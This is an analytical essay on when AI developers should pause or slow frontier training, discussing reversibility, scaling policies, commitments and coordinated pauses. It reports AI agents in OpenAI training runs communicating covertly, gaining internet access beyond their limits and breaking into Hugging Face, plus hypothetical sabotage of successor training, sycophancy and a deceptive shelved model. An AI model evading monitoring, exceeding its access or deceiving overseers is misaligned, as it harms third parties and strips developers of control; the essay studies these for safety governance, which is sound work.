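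How easily a developer can restart also affects where it should set the trigger. If a needless pause delays a safe model by only one period, the loss is 1 instead of 10, and the cut-off for the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.15. If the pause has a chance q of becoming permanent, the cut-off is 0.15 + 1.35q. When q is below 63 per cent, the cut-off is below 1, so the developer should pause even if the test result is equally likely from a safe model and a dangerous one.

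People disagree strongly about q. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

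This objection conflicts with the one about overhangs, because progress will not rebound suddenly if investors have left and restarting is hard. Each objection could be right about pauses of a different length. A pause of a few months would probably leave most of the money and chips in place, while one of several years might not.

A developer can reduce the cost of pausing by planning for it. Irving suggests moving capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of laying them off, and the AI Futures Project would let companies use all their chips to serve customers. If such plans cut the cost of stopping and of restarting from 3 to 1, the developer in the example should stop at a risk of 15.7 per cent instead of 18.6, and could resume at 12.9 per cent instead of 10.

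## Whether a completed step can be undone

A developer can restart after an unnecessary pause, at some cost. Going back after an unwise step may be much harder. In the worked example, going ahead at once was worth 3 and waiting a period was worth 8.1. Suppose that a developer who went ahead with a dangerous model could withdraw it in time to avoid a share s of the loss of 60. Going ahead would then be worth

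0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − s) = 3 + 6s,

which reaches 8.1 when s is 0.85. Withdrawal would have to avoid 85 per cent of the harm before acting first and correcting later was as good as waiting. The acts below run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Act | What the developer can get back | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | The chips, and the choice to continue later | Saved weights, and anything the model did with tools during training |
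| Internal use | Control of the model | Code, data and test results that the model produced |
| Hosted service | Control over who uses the model | Harm already done, users who depend on it, answers that rivals have collected |
| Published weights | Only the official copy | Every downloaded copy |
| Stolen weights | Nothing | A copy whose holder has reason to hide it |
| Published methods | Nothing | Knowledge that improves later models too |

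### Training runs

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the last saved copy. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pauses were expensive, but OpenAI could still train the models afterwards.

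A training run can be fully undone only if the model can't affect anything outside the run, and during reinforcement learning the model may run code and use tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in which AI agents exchanged messages through a shared internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The first message dates from 12 May 2026, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. Stopping the run then would not have undone anything the agent had already done on the internet.

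### Internal use

A model from those runs that OpenAI never intended to release later broke into outside systems during internal tests. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own models on 20 July, 55 days after an agent had first reached the internet.

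Rebuilding the server repaired the damage but did not change the model's tendency to cause it. OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights, but by then agents had obtained private data and copied some of it into a public dataset. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have prevented most of the harm, so the reversibility of internal use depends a good deal on how closely the company monitors it.

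A model can also leave lasting effects inside the company. Suppose it helps write the code that scores the next model's answers and introduces a flaw that rewards a bad habit. The next model learns the habit. Deleting the first model would not remove the habit from the second model's weights, and the second model may help train a third.

Staff can return to the last clean copy of the code and weights and retrain, which takes time, but they have no reason to do so unless they find the flaw. Anthropic's policy therefore describes sabotage as "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed)". Anthropic expects the danger to arise first with models that companies use heavily in their own work, because those models could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe.

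If the chance of finding the flaw is 50 per cent in each generation, the flaw has a one in eight chance of surviving three generations. But if staff rely on the affected models to check for it, the chance of finding it could be close to zero. The flaw could also be accidental. Any safeguard that relied on Astra's poorer safety research would stay weak after OpenAI stopped using the model.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to search them for problems. Such logs could make an otherwise irreversible step merely difficult to undo, because staff could trace everything a suspect model had touched and redo it. They would have to keep the logs where the model could not alter them.

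### Withdrawing a hosted model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and a small trial with users had gone well, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

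By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was quick because OpenAI controlled every copy and still had an earlier version that worked. But OpenAI could not undo decisions that people had made on bad advice in the meantime.

OpenAI had more trouble that August, when it tried to retire GPT-4o altogether. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes of 7 August announcing the model's retirement as GPT-5 launched. Three days later, after users revolted, OpenAI's chief executive announced GPT-4o's return, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. Technically, the company had done much the same thing as in April, sending users' requests to a different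 model, but this time users lost a model they knew instead of getting one back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27 per cent), users expressed some attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users had lost a carefully tuned working tool without notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

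OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), and the company had made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints. OpenAI might well have refused to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 if it had thought the model dangerous. Even so, a fairly small group of users kept in service a model that its developer wanted to remove.

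Advance notice makes a model's withdrawal easier for users. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced o3's retirement 90 days in advance. But a developer that finds a serious danger can't wait 90 days. Developers would do better to tell users at launch that they may withdraw a new model suddenly, and to keep the previous one running as a fallback.

### Weights and methods that have left the company

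In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of the WizardLM-2 model and removed them about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put copies online. Meta tried a more limited release in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them for public download, and Meta never got the copies back. Meta knew about that leak, but a government or criminal group that stole weights would probably keep quiet, so the developer might not know about the theft.

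Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Closing the accounts stops the collection, but the companies keep the answers they already have. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the ability of these companies' models came from Claude.

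Even without theft, a withdrawn model may soon have a public equivalent. The proposal for a pause based on breakout time put the best public weights six to eight months behind the leading models. OpenAI likewise expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face. Withdrawing a dangerous hosted model might therefore give society only some months to strengthen its defences. AI Futures Project points out that the leaders can affect this timetable, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

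Methods spread even more easily than weights because they can be described in a few pages. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to teach its R1 model to reason. Within days a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the main effect in a small model for about $30. Retracting the paper would not have erased what people had learned from it. A good method also stays useful longer than weights because it can improve every model that people train afterwards, which is welcome if it makes them safer.

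### What changes during a pause

During a pause in training, chip factories keep producing, researchers keep finding better methods, and rivals may keep training. So stopping before taking any of these steps may not be the safest choice, even though a developer can't undo some of them.

If compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year and methods become ten times as efficient, the largest step in effective compute that a developer could take after a pause is:

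| What keeps improving | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| Methods only | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Both | 2.7-fold | 7-fold | 50-fold |

The option is therefore larger at the end of the pause than at the start, and more people hold it. After a year of improvements in methods, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips could train the model that the leader had held back.

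This is the compute overhang that critics of pauses object to. Suppose a warning sign appears at a third of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A developer taking 2.7-fold steps would always stop at least once between the warning sign and the dangerous level. On a logarithmic scale, the missed-warning formula gives a sevenfold step a 44 per cent chance (1 − ln 3/ln 7) of passing both at once, and a 50-fold step a 72 per cent chance.

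The overhang makes a large jump possible but not necessary. Two 2.7-fold steps cover about the same distance as one sevenfold step and allow a test in between. But the developer could take them much faster than before the pause, because the chips and methods already exist. A rule for restarting therefore has to set a minimum time between steps as well as a maximum step size. OpenAI resumed in roughly this way in August, using smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved before deciding on the largest run.

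Safety work can also use the extra chips. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model use it covers. During its slowdown, the company moved safety and alignment work onto its new secure systems first. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company shifts compute away from capability research and raises the share for other research from 4 to 11 per cent. If the company's total compute also grew fivefold in a year, that other research would have nearly 14 times as much compute as before.

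Because returns diminish in Gan's model, that would make safety research only about 2.4 times as fast. This is still a real gain, and Gan's learn-then-replay policy depends on growing compute in a similar way. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough unless governments use it to set up something more lasting.

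The value of a pause also depends on what researchers can study during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough to teach researchers much about those dangers. Today's models can, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But a company that stops training while still using its best model for capability research is still moving towards the next step.

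Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development. Whether a halt worsens a developer's position depends largely on what its lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. A compute advantage would survive a slowdown much better than a research lead, but only while export controls kept working.

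### Which steps keep the choice open

A step can be undone if the developer holds every copy of the model, knows what the model has changed, and still has an earlier version to go back to. An isolated training run meets these conditions. A hosted service can meet them for a while, especially if it has few customers and a fallback ready, but this gets harder as people come to depend on it and rivals collect its answers. Publishing the weights breaks the first condition immediately, because other people can then keep copies.

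Internal use is the step most likely to look easier to undo than it is. The company can switch the model off in minutes, and the public has never seen it. But without good logs, the company may not know what the model has changed, and the next model may already have been affected by those changes. OpenAI's hold at the High level and most of Google's holds apply to release, so a company could keep those promises and still take an irreversible step inside its laboratory.

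## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Since May 2025, developers have several times reached their own thresholds or been unable to rule out that they had. In response, they have added safeguards, restricted who could use a model, withheld releases and halted training. The publicly known training halts were all short and came in the second half of 2026.

### Safeguards added on suspicion

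In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These are meant to stop people from using the model to make weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold.

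The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started work on them early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but that the company expected later models might. The company announced no delay to training or release.

Anthropic had also changed its rules shortly beforehand. The 2023 policy promised to define tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, according to the changelog in its current policy. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with access to the systems that handle weights. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model. That may be right, but Anthropic then judged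 itself against a standard it had just relaxed. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an essay from the time, criticised the company for changing its commitments.

In July 2025, OpenAI gave its first "High" rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the High safeguards when it launched the model.

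In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the junior-researcher threshold and kept only a higher one for automated research.

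In these cases the companies acted before they had proof of danger, as a cautious rule requires. But none of them had to give up a model or a training run, so the cases are weak evidence that a company would stop.

### Restricted and withheld releases

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's written policy did not require this restriction. The 2025 version of the policy listed cyberattacks only as an ability to keep under assessment. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 dropped even that.

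OpenAI's restrictions on Astra followed a written trigger. Because GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI released it on 3 September with much stronger protections against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The model went first to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days, but only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The purpose was to let businesses fix their weaknesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A few days is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but not to replace old systems.

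Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the wait for a new model was short. OpenAI based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 on how the model behaved, whereas most published thresholds concern what a model can do.

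A company may also delay a release without a stated trigger. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed publishing a model's weights so it could run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. OpenAI published the weights the following month.

### Halted training

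OpenAI's pause in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, came closest to what if-then commitments describe. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyberattacks. But OpenAI had also just had the Hugging Face breach, so it is unclear whether the test result alone would have led it to pause. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and released it less than four weeks after the Axios report.

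Anthropic postponed pretraining and paused general releases in November, around the time it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but its policy required neither step.

| Case | Trigger | Evidence | Response | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Added safeguards | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" in biology | No definitive evidence | Added safeguards | None announced |
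| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Doing a junior researcher's work | Judged below the threshold, with doubts | Report on sabotage | None announced |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | No written threshold | Skill at cyberattacks | Restricted release | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | "Critical" in cyberattacks | Not ruled out at first, then confirmed | Halted some training, then restricted release | Some weeks |
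| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's alignment standard | Failed alignment tests | Withheld release | Never released as planned; successor in November |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Automated AI research | Overall pace and expected models | Postponed pretraining and paused general release | At least six weeks for pretraining |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A commitment is hardest to keep when it would require a company to stop for a long time while rivals continue. No company has yet been in that position with its original commitment still in force, because Anthropic changed its commitment before reaching that point.

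Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to British government proposals, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was acting "unilaterally".

Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training and study the model if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. If the test had been too strict, the company would write a better one and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

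At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Otherwise, it could not justify having dangerous models by pointing out that other companies had them too.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went much further, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause.

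Anthropic gave three reasons for its new policy. It could not tell from tests whether models had crossed a threshold, so it could not make a convincing case for others to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic also writes in the policy that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism reports that Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

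### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy keeps some promises that depend on rivals. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term that roughly matches the threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
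| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, delaying until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else, such as a close rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

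Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in the last case, which is probably the one that matters most. When the company announced that it had met the research threshold, it could hardly show that no rival was close, because OpenAI had claimed in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models.

Appendix A also lets doubt count in favor of proceeding. Anthropic does not have to delay if it is unsure what its rivals are doing, whereas the older policy required it to add safeguards if it was unsure how dangerous its own model was. Uncertainty about rivals will be common because companies keep much of their safety work and many of their models secret. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also says that rivals' safeguards are very hard to know, and rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these clauses as "pretty low".

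OpenAI and Google start from stricter promises and relax them if rivals are careless. Anthropic's 2024 clause worked the same way but was easier to trigger than OpenAI's, because a rival only had to be on track to reach the threshold and did not need to have released a model. Anthropic now starts from a modest promise and tightens it if rivals are careful. But one careless company with a strong model would leave all three free to continue with less protection than they think the danger requires.

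### The argument over the change

Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and led the rewrite, though he wrote the post in his own name. He argues that such policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never their main aim. METR's original 2023 description of the idea already allowed a developer to continue if others would not stop, provided the developer openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

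Karnofsky credits the old policy with success on its first aim. Protecting models against misuse needed work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment helped to get it done. But leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the later levels within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from the strongest state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years. That created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed the line, or that its safeguards were good enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure.

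If Karnofsky is right, attaching a severe penalty to a test result can make the result less reliable. That would be a serious flaw in any rule where the company that must pause also judges the test results, though outside testers would reduce the problem. Removing the penalty relieves the pressure on the company, but the rule then no longer requires a pause.

Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause would have alerted anyone. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not show whether the weapons risk was low or high, even though it had paid for a large trial. A company that paused at that point might look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can specify them well enough to promise one now.

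Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the old promise, but argues that people had relied on it. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but that Anthropic should still answer for breaking a promise. More broadly, he objects that a commitment isn't firm if its maker can keep trying out different ones.

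The policy always stated that the board could change it. But Anthropic benefited when employees, critics and governments believed the company would pause, and it did little to correct them. Karnofsky himself holds the company responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new reports for covering some models that the company uses only internally. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals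 and grades its own progress.

Events later in 2026 gave some support to each side. In February, Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause in August is a partial counterexample, though it lasted only weeks. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". Anthropic has since postponed a training run with no rule requiring it, which shows that flexibility can also lead to caution. But Lifland estimates that the postponement will barely delay dangerous capabilities, so it does little to settle whether Mowshowitz was wrong.

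### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them. People who expect this have less reason to stay off the flood plain.

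A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose that a company gains 4 in trust and goodwill by making one. There is a 30 per cent chance that the trigger will fire before the safeguards are ready, and pausing would then cost the company 10. Keeping the promise is worth

4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1,

so the company should make it. Once the trigger fires, however, the company already has the 4. If breaking the promise costs it 6 in lost reputation, it will do that instead of losing 10 by pausing. A company that everyone believes, but that would in fact break its promise, can expect 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.2. That is more than an honest company gets. If outsiders see this coming, they give the company no credit, and an honest company loses the chance to gain 1.

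The company may also be able to rewrite its promise before the trigger is reached. Suppose it loses only 2 by doing so, because an early and open change looks better than a last-minute one. While the chance of reaching the trigger is 30 per cent, the expected loss from breaking the promise later is 1.8, so the company keeps the promise. If danger approaches and the chance rises to 60 per cent, the expected loss rises to 3.6 and the company does better to rewrite the promise.

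Anthropic's timing fits this pattern, since it changed the rule when leadership thought the later thresholds might be near. The same timing would also fit a company that had honestly learned that its rule was a bad one. One reason Anthropic gave was that the tests were ambiguous, and it could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous they would be. But it also cited the argument about careless rivals, which it had considered and rejected in 2023 as a route to a "race to the bottom".

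Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem only because a regulator with steady aims sets it, not the company.

### What could bind a developer

The most obvious remedy is a penalty for breaking the promise. In the example, with a fine of 5, the company would lose 11 instead of 6 by breaking it, so it would pause. The company should even welcome the fine, because outsiders would then believe the promise and the company would gain 1.

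But a fine for breaking a rule could make things worse if there is no fine for rewriting it. Keeping the promise now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while rewriting it still costs 2, so the company would rewrite it at once. California's law has this weakness because it penalises developers for violating frameworks they write themselves. A law would constrain developers more if it set the conditions for stopping or required outside approval to relax them.

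Anthropic has some outside oversight, but little of it covers changes to the policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest, must approve some of the company's risk reports, and since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of them. When Anthropic rewrites the policy, the board only has to consult the Trust. Letting the Trust veto weaker rules would be a simple improvement, though its members would face many of the same arguments about competition.

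A notice period would also help. If Anthropic had needed to wait twelve months before relaxing its policy, the old version would still have applied in November 2026, when the company announced that it had met the research threshold. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at the corresponding level. The two policies define that level differently, so Anthropic might not have met the old threshold on the same date. A notice period would also keep a bad rule in force for a year, so it should apply only to changes that weaken protection, and an outside body should be able to approve an exception in an emergency.

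Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite of the policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He gives this as evidence that the company could not simply revise its promises at any time. The effort and bad publicity delayed the change but did not prevent it.

A company can also make a promise to pause easier to keep by reducing how much it would lose by pausing. If savings and work for existing customers cut that loss from 10 to 5, the company in the example would pause even without a fine, because it would lose 6 by breaking the promise. Anthropic's 2023 plan to arrange its finances for a pause would have helped in this way.

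None of these measures addresses Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation.

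## Pauses that rivals keep together

A company gives up less by pausing if its rivals pause too. In the worked example, a developer with no rival should wait, because waiting is worth 8.1 and going ahead is worth 3. Now suppose two developers hold the same technology, which is either safe for both or dangerous for both. A developer that goes ahead alone takes the whole benefit of 10, and two that act together share it. A catastrophe costs 60 whoever causes it. One developer can then expect:

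| What the two developers do | If it bears the whole loss | If it bears only 5 of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait, learn the truth and share the benefit | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| It goes ahead while the rival waits | 3 | 8.5 |
| Both go ahead | −1.5 | 4 |
| It waits while the rival goes ahead | −6 | −0.5 |

A developer that bears the whole loss will wait only if it is at least about 81 per cent sure that its rival will wait too, so two such developers mainly need to reassure each other. A developer that bears only 5 does better by going ahead whatever its rival does, so reassurance is not enough and somebody has to penalise going ahead.

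### When rivals race and when they all hold back

Economists call these situations option games, because the best time to exercise an option depends on when others exercise theirs. The usual result is preemption, in which each firm acts early for fear that the other will act first.

Helen Weeds found an exception in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002). In her model, two firms can each pay to start research on the same invention. The first to succeed wins a patent whose value fluctuates at random, and the other gets nothing. Suppose that starting costs 1, interest is 4 per cent, the patent's value has no upward or downward trend, and a firm's research takes five years on average. The firms should start when the patent's value reaches these levels:

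| Volatility | A firm with no rival | The first firm, if they race | Both firms, if they hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.3 | Not stable, because one would break away |
| 50% | 5.9 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

At 20 per cent, competition destroys nearly all the value of waiting, since a lone firm would break even at 1.2. At 50 per cent, both firms may wait even longer than a lone firm would, because each knows that if it starts, the other will follow and both will be in an expensive race.

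This restraint is fragile. The firms could still race at 50 per cent volatility if each expects a race. If research took one year on average instead of five, one firm would start first instead of waiting, even at that volatility. The restraint also depends on the firms seeing each other start. AI developers can train a model within months and use it in secret, so uncertainty alone is unlikely to hold them back.

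### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way for developers to stop together when one of them finds a danger:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and releasing similar models. It restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
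3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. The news can come from the developer, a public announcement, or a third party such as a shared auditor.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

A developer that reports a danger under this scheme does not give its rivals a lead, so it has less reason to hide the result. But one company's false alarm stops every participating developer, so needless pauses become more likely as more developers join. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, though they do not say how high it should be or how to decide which models count as similar. A rival that wanted to continue could easily argue that its own model was different.

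"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a joint pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Competition law is the main legal obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements hurt customers, and a joint pause could look like one even if its purpose is safety. A direct agreement between developers carries the most legal risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest that involving a third party could avoid some of the problem, and a legal duty to pause would avoid more of it, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

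### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea in September because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

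The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls some forms of the second step "legally challenging" without government support, the difficulty Alaga and Schuett had identified.

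In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits include the 60-to-90-day wait. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed the September call, as did Elon Musk. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to protect itself from competition.

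A joint slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking, which suits the leading companies, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the leaders' self-interest does not show that the danger is imaginary, and Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. That self-interest is a better reason to keep the companies from writing the details of a limit than to reject all limits.

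The White House chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, but a company can accept evaluators without limiting how fast it scales.

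### How long a paused leader stays ahead

A government that slows its own companies may worry that a foreign rival will overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time the government would have.

The follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and by copying, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

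T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Suppose the follower is 40 units behind. Each month it adds 1 unit by itself and closes a tenth of the remaining gap by copying, so at first it advances 5 units a month. If the leader had been moving at that speed before it halted, its lead would be eight months. But the follower would take ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 months, to catch up with the halted leader, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

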